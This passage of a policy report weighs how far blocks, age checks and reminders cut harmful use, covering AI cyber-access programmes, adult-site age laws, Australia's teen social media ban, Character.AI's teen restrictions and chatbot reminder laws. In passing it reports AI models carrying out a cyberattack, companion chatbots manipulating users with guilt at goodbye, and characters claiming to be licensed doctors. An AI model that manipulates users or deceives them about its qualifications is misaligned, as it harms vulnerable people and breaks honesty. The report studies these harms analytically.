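Another approach is to give people the results of a model's work without letting them control the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that uses Mythos 5 to find flaws in a company's code and suggest fixes. The user receives the flaws and fixes but can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. This approach requires much less trust in each user, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face's responders with an unusual task like reconstructing an attack.

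OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, but admitted Hugging Face to it only after discovering that OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack. In its account of the incident, OpenAI encourages other defenders to apply but doesn't explain who qualifies, how long a review takes or how many have joined.

Figures on uptake are scarce. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the number of organisations with access to Mythos at about 200 in June, including those newly added. Anthropic doesn't give a membership total on its Cyber Verification Program pages, though it attributes the slow Red Team reviews to high demand. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that whoever approves a list of a few hundred organisations can't predict who will be attacked next. Opening Defense Access to individuals and ordinary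 security teams partly addresses this objection, but only for those who apply in advance.

### How many users move to open-weight models

No one seems to have published a measure of how many people, legitimate or malicious, switch to an open-weight model after a safeguard blocks them. Hugging Face is one well-documented case of such a switch. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) describes Fable 5's suspension as an opening for Chinese competitors, and Soni and Singh report that models such as GLM-5.2 are gaining ground in Silicon Valley. Lawfare argues that open-weight models fill a gap left by American developers.

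Blocks are only one possible reason for this growth. GLM-5.2 reportedly performs about as well as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and running it privately appeals to companies with sensitive data. Hugging Face switched because of a block, but it now has a second reason to use a model of its own.

How much harm a block prevents depends heavily on the share of blocked attackers who switch to another model, and that number is missing. Suppose an open-weight model lets an attacker do 75% as much damage as the blocked one. If every blocked attacker switches to it, the block prevents 25% of the harm. If half switch and half give up, the block prevents 62.5%.

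Researchers track where users go after age checks by estimating website visits, but outsiders can't make similar estimates for models run on people's own computers. A hosted service can't see where a blocked user goes, and download counts don't show who is using a model or for what. A survey of security teams could give a rough estimate of such use among defenders. To estimate it among attackers, investigators would have to identify the model behind each attack, which may be impossible from the victim's side. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of its attackers' actions but didn't know which model had produced them until OpenAI told it.

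## Age checks on adult websites

Age checks on adult websites provide the most detailed measurements of where people go when a service stops them. Economists have followed the same devices before and after US state laws led Pornhub to block local visitors, so they could see how much viewing stopped, moved to other sites or continued on the restricted ones. The studies of warnings on abusive searches had no data from other sites.

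### The laws and how sites responded

Louisiana's age-verification law took effect on January 1, 2023, and 24 more states had passed similar laws by May 2026. Most cover sites where at least a third of the content is pornographic. These sites must verify that every visitor is 18 or older, for example with a government ID, a credit card or software that estimates age from a face. Having visitors tick a box to say they are adults isn't enough. In Louisiana, a site that ignores the law risks penalties of up to $5,000 a day. The US Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in June 2025.

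Pornhub, the most visited adult site, responded in most of these states by blocking everyone, including adults. It stayed open in Louisiana, where an outside company checks visitors' ages, and in Ohio, where it argues that the law doesn't apply to it. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest video sites, kept operating without age checks. Their parent company is in the Czech Republic, and it was unclear whether a state could sue a foreign company. Florida has since sued over both sites.

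Pornhub decides whom to block by checking each visitor's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and shows roughly where it is. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the user's address by sending their traffic through a server somewhere else, so the website receives the server's address instead. If someone in Texas connects through a server in California, Pornhub lets them in as a visitor from California.

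### Where the time went

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from January 2022 to December 2024 collected by Comscore, a company that rewards people for installing tracking software. The panel included about 550,000 US computers, phones and tablets, some of which joined or left during that period. Comscore assigns each device to the area where its owner lives, regardless of its IP address, so visits through a VPN still count towards the owner's home state.

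Fifteen states in the study had their access to Pornhub restricted during this period, on different dates. Louisiana began requiring age checks, and the other fourteen lost access. For each state, the researchers compared the change in viewing time with the change over the same weeks in states that still had normal access. For example, if viewing fell by 12% in Utah and 2% in the comparison states, they would attribute a fall of about 10% to the restriction.

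Before the restrictions, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 largest adult sites. The average is low partly because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site. The next table shows what happened in the second month after the restrictions began. The "after" figures are the earlier averages plus the estimated effects.

| Sites | Minutes a week before | Minutes a week after |
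| --- | --- | --- |
| Pornhub | 1.40 | 0.64 |
| Other sites that restricted access | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| XVideos | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| XNXX | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Other sites that didn't restrict access | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Total | 4.68 | 4.19 |

Brown and colleagues divide the original viewing time into four parts. Noncompliance is time that people were already spending on sites that never restricted access. Circumvention is time that continued on restricted sites, and substitution is time that moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones. Abandonment is time that people stopped spending on these sites.

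| Response | Out of every 100 hours | Share of the 50 restricted hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noncompliance | 50 | – |
| Circumvention | 30 | 60% |
| Substitution | 10 | 20% |
| Abandonment | 10 | 20% |

Viewing on the restricted sites therefore fell from 50 hours to 30, a drop of 40%. Half of the lost time moved to sites without restrictions, so total viewing fell by only 10%.

If as much harmful use moves to new sites as stops, then by the earlier formula total harm falls unless the new sites are more than twice as harmful as the old ones. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful move to fringe sites. Almost all the use that moved went to XVideos and XNXX, and time spent on more than 200,000 smaller adult sites did not detectably rise.

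Across all adult sites, viewing fell by about 3% in the first month and 8% in the second (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 11%). People therefore didn't quickly return to their old habits, but the study followed each state for only about two months.

### How much of the circumvention used VPNs

Brown and colleagues attribute the 30 hours of circumvention to VPNs. They infer this from the time people still spent on restricted sites, since Comscore's data don't show whether a device was using a VPN.

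The inference is fairly strong for Pornhub, because people in most of the affected states had no legal way to access it. Some of the remaining time may have been spent on the page announcing the block, or on age-checked visits in Louisiana. The inference is weaker for the smaller restricted sites, which account for more than half of the circumvention (0.77 of 1.41 minutes). Viewing on those sites fell by only about 22%, compared with 54% on Pornhub.

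Some of these sites let adults in after an age check, and the study counts those legal visits as circumvention. The researchers expect these visits to matter little because Pornhub made up the "vast majority" of time on restricted sites, but its share was 59% by their figures. They also classified sites partly by visiting them in May 2026, 17 months after the browsing data end, so some sites may have had no restrictions during the study.

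If VPNs explain only the time on Pornhub, they account for about 14 of every 100 hours instead of 30. The true figure is probably between the two. The 10% fall in total viewing doesn't depend on which figure is right, because it is measured across all time spent on the 25 sites, however people reached them.

### What the panel says about minors

The laws are meant to protect minors, but Comscore doesn't track minors' devices, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence, which is mixed.

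Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. If teenagers behave like young adults, the laws affect them less than they affect most people. But viewing fell more on computers in households with children than in other households. Children may have done some of the viewing on those computers, which would suggest that the laws affect children more. Parents may also differ from other adults for reasons unrelated to their children's browsing.

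The panel has other gaps. Computers make up 87% of its devices, while Pornhub reports that 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. Comscore also can't track private browsing, which doesn't get around a block but which many people may normally use to visit these sites. In a British survey by the regulator Ofcom, 52% of people who watch pornography online said they always use private browsing for it. The responses could be larger or smaller among people the panel misses.

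The study also measures the effect of blocking access more than the effect of checking ages. A block and a perfect age check would have the same effect on a 15-year-old, but an adult can pass the check. The 10% fall among adults is therefore a poor guide to what happens when sites let adults verify their age.

### Why search data can't measure total use

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same laws using Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is over time. The study compared each state with a law to a weighted mix of other states whose earlier searches had followed a similar pattern. Three months after the laws, searches were 51% lower than expected for Pornhub, 48.1% higher for XVideos, and 23.6% higher for VPNs.

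XVideos gained only about a third as many searches as Pornhub lost, although Pornhub's 51% fall and XVideos's 48% rise look similar. Pornhub originally had about three times as many searches as XVideos, according to an earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025). For every 300 Pornhub searches and 100 XVideos searches, the changes leave 147 and 148, so the total falls from 400 to 295, or 26%.

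The 26% figure covers only two sites, which make up about 40% of the market. It doesn't measure the fall in overall use because it excludes most of the sites people could use instead. In the Comscore data, time on the same two sites fell by 19%, but time on the 25 largest sites fell by only 10%.

Google Trends also scales each term from 0 to 100 relative to its own peak and doesn't give the number of searches. It misses people who type a site's address or use a bookmark. It assigns searches to states by IP address, so a Texan using a VPN server in California counts as a Californian, which exaggerates the fall in Texas. Someone whose usual site is blocked may also search more while watching less. Searches for "porn" rose by 4.3% in the study, even though Brown and colleagues found that viewing fell.

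Search data can still show the direction of change. Lang and colleagues produced 3,200 estimates using different methods and assumptions, and the shift from Pornhub to XVideos appeared in about 98% of the relevant estimates.

### Weighing minors deterred against adults deterred

George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, proposed a test for whether the laws are worthwhile. In *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025), a law passes if

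minors deterred × harm avoided per minor > adults deterred × benefit lost per adult

Ford estimates that 30% of 13- to 17-year-olds deliberately view pornography, compared with 75% of adults under 65. Because there are also far more adults, there are about 25 adult viewers for every minor who views it. If a law deters the same share of each group, it does more good than harm only if viewing harms a minor more than about 25 times as much as it benefits an adult.

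Ford then uses surveys of VPN use to estimate how many people in each group the laws deter, and concludes that the harm would have to be 20 times the benefit. Ford says minors are 1.25 times as likely as adults to be deterred, which matches VPN use among adults under 30 (40%) divided by VPN use among all adults (32%). This seems to be a mistake, because a block is least likely to deter people with VPNs. If the laws deterred everyone without a VPN, they would deter 60% of the younger group and 68% of all adults. The harm would then have to be about 28 times the benefit, which makes Ford's case against the laws slightly stronger.

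The larger problem is that nobody has measured how many US minors the laws deter. The result depends heavily on that number, as this example with 1,000 adult viewers and 40 minors shows:

| Share deterred | Adults | Minors | Harm per minor needed, relative to the benefit per adult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of both groups | 100 | 4 | 25 times |
| 10% of adults, 30% of minors | 100 | 12 | 8.3 times |
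| 2% of adults, 30% of minors | 20 | 12 | 1.7 times |

The 10% for adults comes from Brown and colleagues' figure for viewing time, and the other rates are invented. The last row could describe an age check that most adults are willing to complete. The example leaves out the burden on adults who complete a check or pay for a VPN, and any risk from unsafe VPNs. Ford warns that many free VPNs contain malware or leak users' data.

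Supporters of the laws reply that even a modest fall in viewing among minors may outweigh the drawbacks if the harm to each child is serious. They also dispute whom Ford counts. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs*, an article in a trade publication that covers the age-check industry, argues that a main aim of the laws is to stop young children from stumbling on explicit material. Ford's estimate starts at age 13 and includes only deliberate viewing. A seven-year-old who follows a link by accident is much less likely than a 16-year-old to have a VPN ready. The article cites an industry association's comparison of the laws to speed limits, which are useful even though most drivers break them.

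This objection to Ford's ratio is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the laws pass the test. In their review of earlier research, Lang and colleagues note that the evidence of harm to minors is mostly correlational, since researchers can't ethically show them pornography in an experiment. Young people who are already struggling may be more likely to seek it out. Reasonable people can therefore disagree by a large factor about the harm per minor, and about how much weight to give an adult's legal right.

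### Age checks in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act provides better evidence about checks that adults can pass. Since July 2025, it has required all sites that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. (Sites that publish their own pornography have had to use them since January 2025.) Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had checks by June 2026. Ten more blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 were open to anyone.

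On the pornography sites that gave Ofcom data, software that estimates age from a face made up 68% of completed checks. Email checks and mobile phone account checks each made up 12%. The median cost to the companies Ofcom studied was about 6p per check. Losing visitors costs sites more, especially free sites that depend on advertising.

Estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. This figure isn't comparable with the 10% fall in the US, because the British estimate has no comparison group and misses people who were already connected to a VPN when they started browsing. It also counts a person once for each site they visit in a day. If someone who used to visit five sites a day completes a check on one and stops visiting the other four, the count falls by 80%, even if they watch as much as before.

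Ofcom estimates that daily users of VPN apps increased from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million. Earlier data from another supplier showed use doubling to about 1.5 million and then falling to 900,000 by November 2025, so it's unclear how much of the increase lasted. Neither source shows why people used a VPN or how old they were.

Privacy is one reason adults avoid the checks. Among former viewers who said they wouldn't return because of concerns about proving their age, 76% didn't want to share personal information with such sites. Their concern has some basis, because an attack on a company that handled customer service for the chat platform Discord may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The company had used the photos to review appeals about age.

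Some people moved to sites without checks. Of 17 such sites that Ofcom followed, 10 gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. Search engines make these sites easy to find. In Ofcom's tests, a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites with neither an age check nor a block on British visitors. The share on Bing, measured with a somewhat different method, was 54%.

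Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73% of those sites have since added checks or blocked British visitors. It has fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million. Enforcement could make a large difference, judging by the US, where half the viewing time was already on sites that ignored the law. If every site there had restricted access and 60% of viewing had continued anyway, total viewing would have fallen by 40% instead of 10%. The fall would probably have been smaller than that, because some of the people who moved to XVideos would have got a VPN instead.

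### What British children did

Ofcom also tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. Its *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) reports that 8% of the children visited a pornography site in a month. Half of that 8% visited only sites with age checks. Of all visits, 87% lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many ended at an age check or a block.

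The other half, 4% of all the children, visited at least one site without a check and probably saw pornography. Many seemed to be looking for a site they could enter. In an earlier round of the study, one 14-year-old boy had spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and visited no other pornography site. After the checks began, he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one without a check. The checks on some sites doubled the time he spent on pornography sites, although he spent part of that time searching for one he could enter.

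Ofcom concludes that age checks deter children, and the short visits are consistent with that. But Ofcom changed its methods between the two rounds, so it couldn't compare the share of children who visited before and after. Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of them visited more sites than before. The tracker also switched off when a child turned on a personal VPN on an iPhone or iPad, so the study could have missed some of the most determined children.

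Surveys give very different figures for circumvention, depending on the question. In BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a government-commissioned survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17, 39% said they had got around any kind of age check. Many had entered a false date of birth. Only 10% of all the children had changed their apparent location to get around a check. In a separate Ofcom survey, 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got around one of the stronger checks, such as a face scan, in the past year. Children may not admit this to a researcher, so the true share could be higher.

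In the BMG survey, 37% of children said they had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check, nearly as many as said they had got around one. That figure covers all kinds of services, not just pornography. Parents sometimes help, too. Of the children who had used a VPN, 43% said a parent paid for it, though most said they used one for something other than reaching age-restricted material.

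### Australia's social media ban

Australia has applied age limits to a much larger group of services. Since December 10, 2025, major social media platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. *Early days Early Insights* (2026), a report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, compares surveys of children and parents taken just before the ban with surveys taken three months after it began.

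The share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. Use fell less than the drop in accounts might suggest, since people can view some platforms without one. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that about eight in ten teens were still using social media.

Much of this was noncompliance by the platforms. According to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*, around half of the teenagers still using the apps said nobody had checked their age. Those teenagers had no check to get around, so their continued use is weak evidence of how well a thorough check would work.

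Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that, in an independent study of 408 adolescents, more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months. About two-thirds of participants had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or a photo-based check. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's.

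Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, whom the ban doesn't cover. If use would also have risen among the younger groups without the ban, the ban had a larger effect than the before-and-after comparison suggests. But with only 408 participants, small differences between age groups could be due to chance.

Some teenagers also seem to have switched to other services. The Next Web reports that Reddit use rose as some teenagers moved there, and Politis' *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban* reports increases in messaging and gaming. Counts of accounts and users can't show whether those children are better off, because that depends on what they encounter in group chats and games.

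## Age limits and reminders in companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI systems that people use mainly for conversation and company. A user can talk about their day, role-play with a fictional character or design a companion with a chosen personality. In a presentation on a survey by Common Sense Media, which rates media for children, Robb describes Character.AI as the most popular of these platforms among teenagers. A teenager who loses a companion chatbot may lose a character they have talked to every day for months, whereas one kept off Pornhub by an age check can find similar videos elsewhere.

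### Why Character.AI stopped teenagers from chatting

Character.AI opened in 2022 and let users create characters for others to talk to. It accepted users from age 13, or 16 in the EU. Several families then sued, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides or self-harm. *How do teens really use AI companions?* (Blake, Velloso and Carter) reports that the company first tried parental controls and stricter content filters.

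On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to "open-ended" chat by November 25. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company planned to lower this limit gradually.

Teenagers could keep their accounts, read their old conversations, and make videos, stories and streams with the characters. In the Stories feature, the user picks characters and a premise, then steers the plot by making choices. This gives teenagers some of the role-play without an open-ended private conversation. It was also an attempt to keep them from looking for a riskier product elsewhere by offering a safer one on the same site.

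Character.AI combined its own age-detection model with outside services such as Persona to find users under 18, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The model was to use people's conversations, their other activity on the platform and information from connected social media accounts. The campaign group ParentsTogether welcomed the restriction on under-18s but complained that it was unclear how the company would enforce it.

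Enforcement may also have taken longer than planned. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams. According to the declaration, restrictions began in October 2025, and teenagers lost open-ended chat altogether several months later.

### Where the teenagers went

No published study seems to have followed the excluded teenagers, as the Comscore panel followed adults whose access to Pornhub changed. Character.AI doesn't appear to have published how many of them used Stories or left. The remaining evidence is indirect, starting with visits to its website, which DemandSage gives from Similarweb's estimates:

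| Month | Visits (millions) | Visits per day (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 185.5 | 6.0 |
| November 2025 | 181.2 | 6.0 |
| December 2025 | 191.2 | 6.2 |
| January 2026 | 194.4 | 6.3 |

Visits dipped in November only because the month was shorter, and they rose afterward. Shortly before the restriction, less than 10% of the platform's roughly 20 million monthly users said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. If these users had made 10% of the visits and all stopped coming, visits would have fallen by about 18 million a month. But teenagers could still visit for Stories, some had probably claimed to be adults, and growth among adults could have hidden the loss. The table also excludes the mobile app.

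By October 2026, Adams put monthly users at about 12 million. If that is comparable with the earlier 20 million, users who had said they were under 18 could account for at most a quarter of the fall. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes other reasons to leave. Users were angry about advertisements, usage limits, the removal of AI models they liked, new content filters and age verification, and some set up forums to look for alternatives.

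Rijo also points out that the declaration doesn't make clear whether Adams's figure dates from before or after the restriction. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 40 states and territories cite another number, 2.1 million US accounts declared as under 18. An account can stay open after its owner stops chatting, so the number doesn't show how many teenagers remained active.

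AppGoblin's *PolyBuzz* estimates that total installs of that rival companion app rose from 27.5 million to 48.3 million in the year to June 2026. The latest monthly gain was 2.1 million, compared with an average of 1.7 million over the year. This could reflect users switching from other companion apps or ordinary growth, and install counts don't include users' ages or which apps they used before.

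The clearest evidence that some users switched to other sites comes from developers who recruited them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found teenagers pleading for alternatives on Reddit, where small companion sites advertised to them. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, said, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25.

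Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. The founder of one, Seewa AI, could read every conversation, although the site told users their chats were encrypted. Another, OpenCharacter, let users connect AI models with their safeguards removed.

These sites are small, though. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and OpenCharacter about 100,000. Even if every OpenCharacter user were an American teenager from Character.AI, they would be less than 5% of the 2.1 million accounts. The Bureau reviewed dozens of sites, so the total could be much larger, but interviews with four developers aren't enough to estimate it.

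Surveys of teenagers don't measure substitution either. Common Sense Media (2026) asked 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 about AI and found that 86% used it, nearly a quarter of them daily. To measure substitution, researchers would have to ask former Character.AI users what they did after they lost access.

The number of teenagers who move to other sites matters because those sites may be more harmful. Suppose that of every 100 excluded teenagers, 20 give up companion chatbots, 40 move to another site and 40 get back into Character.AI by passing as adults. By the earlier formula, total harm rises if the new site is more than 1.5 times as harmful as Character.AI was. A site with no real age check and a developer reading the chats might be that much worse, but open-ended chat on Character.AI was already unsafe. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied 1,200 exchanges in which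 users said goodbye to companion apps, including Character.AI and PolyBuzz. He found emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, in 37.4% of the apps' replies.

### The end of the teenage version

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that Adams's declaration cites legal costs, the difficulty of making a profit and investors' fear of lawsuits. The company was losing $8–9 million a month on revenue of $5.3 million, so it is hard to say how much the age limit contributed.

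A buyer has since agreed to pay more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults will keep their characters and chat histories, but accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. If the sale closes at the end of December as planned, teenagers who stayed for Stories will lose those accounts too, and may start looking for alternatives a year after the others did.

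### What teenagers gained and lost

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They presented the study at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, before the restriction, but some describe earlier losses of characters to filters or deletions.

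| What the post described | Share of 318 posts |
| --- | --- |
| Frustration at their own use | 18.9% |
| Attachment to characters | 13.5% |
| Using the chatbot to cope with distress or problems | 12.3% |
| Losing relationships or becoming more isolated | 7.6% |
| Distress or anger at changes to the platform | 6.9% |
| Using it less after making friends or starting a relationship | 5.7% |
| Leaving because of stricter filters | 5.4% |
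| Giving up hobbies | 5.0% |
| Trying similar sites | 1.9% |

The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", so the percentages don't describe teenage users in general. Some of these heavy users said they had lost sleep, skipped classes or stopped drawing, and one reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Others said a character had replaced a missing parent or served as a free therapist. An age limit could therefore free up a teenager's time but also remove their main way of coping.

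Several teenagers grieved when characters disappeared. One wrote about crying when a favourite bot was down, and those who tried other apps often found that the apps didn't feel the same. This attachment to particular characters might limit switching, at least at first, because a new site doesn't have them.

Namvarpour and colleagues warn that strict filters pushed some teenagers off the platform without meeting the needs that had brought them there. The concern is reasonable, but the study didn't follow anyone after they left. Of the 318 posts, 17 described leaving over filters and six described trying similar sites. People who were happy on another service would have had little reason to keep posting on Character.AI's forum.

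Losing a companion chatbot could also help in the long run. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four countries for a year. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and this may then have made them lonelier. If teenagers respond similarly, a sudden ban could distress them at first but benefit them months later.

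Blake and colleagues at the University of Sydney stress that teenagers use companion chatbots more creatively than many adults assume. Stories may suit teenagers who came to invent characters and plots, but it offers much less to someone who came to talk about a breakup.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI also gives teenagers a different product, but lets them keep chatting. In August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 that reduces sexual, romantic and violent role-play and other sensitive content.

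The age prediction system uses how long an account has existed and how people use it, as well as the topics and times of day mentioned earlier. Its prediction can override the date of birth the user entered, and it can change, so an adult's account may suddenly switch to the teenage version. OpenAI then sends the user an email and a prompt to verify their age.

Adults can appeal from their account settings through the selfie or ID check described earlier. Persona sometimes asks for both, and it deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the ID or selfie, and stops running age prediction on the account. Adults who don't want to verify can keep using the account with the teenage protections.

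OpenAI says ChatGPT's age-detection system is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults the system classed as teenagers, who thought proving their age would invade their privacy. These complaints don't show how common the mistake is. Suppose 10% of a million accounts belong to minors, and the system catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would then put 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults in the teenage version, so a third of the accounts there would belong to adults.

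The system would also leave 10,000 minors in the adult version, and few of them would complain. Parents can't easily correct this mistake. If they learn that a linked account is about to lose its teenage protections, OpenAI tells them to talk to the teenager, because only the account holder can verify their age. A 15-year-old who prefers the adult version has no reason to verify. Most complaints will therefore come from adults wrongly placed in the teenage version, and a company that adjusts its system in response may put more minors in the adult one.

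An adult mistaken for a minor loses less on ChatGPT than on Character.AI, because the teenage version of ChatGPT still answers most questions. This makes it easier to justify treating ChatGPT users as minors when their age is uncertain.

### What California and New York require

Two state laws rely mainly on lighter friction. New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's SB 243 on January 1, 2026. As enacted, they require the following:

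| | New York | California (SB 243) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling users they are talking to an AI | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day | If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and always for known minors |
| Repeated reminders | Every three hours of continued use, for everyone | Every three hours, for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A procedure for detecting them and referring users to crisis services | A published procedure for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services |
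| Enforcement | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |

California also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for known minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct.

Most users will rarely see a three-hour reminder. Character.AI's users averaged about two hours a day, and OpenCharacter's about 30 minutes, with only the top 1% reaching three or four hours. Someone who chats for two hours every evening would never trigger it. The teenager with 89 hours of screen time in a week would get about four a day if they chatted without a break. The reminders therefore reach the heaviest users, who may need them most but also have the most opportunity to get used to them, as people do with browser warnings.

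California's reminders also depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor. A teenager who has passed as an adult gets neither the reminder nor the suggestion to take a break.

Crisis messages are closer to the targeted warnings on search engines, since they appear only when a conversation contains signs of danger. A user may take the message as a refusal to listen, particularly if it ends the conversation. From July 2027, companies must report to California how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous year. These counts will show how often the messages appeared, but not whether anyone contacted the service or was safer afterwards.

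More rules may follow. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for a Washington think tank, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. It argues that age verification and blanket bans failed on social media and will fail with chatbots too, and it favors parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

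### Whether reminders reduce dependence

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on whether reminding people that a companion is an AI makes them less dependent or less distressed. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* arguing that these reminders may fail and could do harm.

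They question the assumption that people become attached because they forget what they are talking to. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence "does not currently support this idea". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), published after the commentary, examined 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and found that knowing a companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt, grief or distress.

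A reminder might even strengthen the attachment. Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in chatbots partly because they believe a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. If so, reminding them that the chatbot is a machine could encourage them to disclose more, and disclosure builds attachment. WUWM (2026) also reports the authors' concern that these disclosures lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

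The most serious concern is that the reminder may confirm to lonely users that they have nobody to talk to. University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Campos-Castillo's warning that, in extreme cases, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide had expressed a similar wish in a final message. This shows that the thought can occur, but not that a reminder caused it or how often one would.

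The commentary doesn't appear to have drawn a published reply, but some people who deal with chatbot harms favour the measures it questions. Sam Geisler, a lawyer interviewed by the Bureau, considers reality checks, break prompts and session limits basic safeguards. Reminders can also correct false beliefs. Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI because characters on the platform claimed to be licensed medical professionals. A user who believes such a claim could follow dangerous advice. A clear notice at the start may help that user, even if it does nothing for someone who loves a companion they know is artificial.

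Break prompts can suggest stopping without mentioning that the companion isn't real, which is the most painful part of the message. But they will probably achieve little if the companion's next message pressures the user to stay. In De Freitas's follow-up research, manipulative replies increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times.

Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them. A company could randomly assign adult users to get no reminder, a notice at the start, a reminder during the conversation or a break prompt, and then measure their loneliness and distress as well as time spent. It would need to report the results for lonely users separately, because the average could look harmless even if a reminder slightly helped 95% of users and badly hurt the other 5%.

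## Workplace and national bans on AI tools

Employers restrict AI tools mainly to stop staff from sending confidential information to outside companies. An employee who wants a chatbot to summarise a contract or fix a bug usually has to give it the contract or the code. A ban prevents the disclosure if the employee works without AI, but anyone with a phone can open the same chatbot through a personal account. "Shadow AI" is the usual name for AI tools that staff use at work without their employer's approval.

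### What changes with a personal account

A personal account may run the same model as a company account, but with a company account the employer can agree terms with the provider about how long it keeps the data and whether it trains models on them. The employer can also log what staff send. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) warns that when staff use personal accounts, employers may be unable to check where the provider stores the data, have it deleted, or prove to a regulator that they handled it properly. After a leak, they may not know which data were exposed.

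### Samsung's ban and how it ended

In April 2023, Korean media reported that Samsung Electronics employees had put sensitive data into ChatGPT. One had uploaded confidential source code to fix a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting to get minutes. On May 1, Samsung told staff that it was banning tools like ChatGPT and that anyone who broke its security rules could lose their job. The company later called the ban temporary and promised to build its own tools (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*).

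At the time, OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT. Only a week earlier, it had announced that it would let individual users opt out and would opt business subscribers out automatically. Samsung therefore had few acceptable ways to allow ChatGPT.

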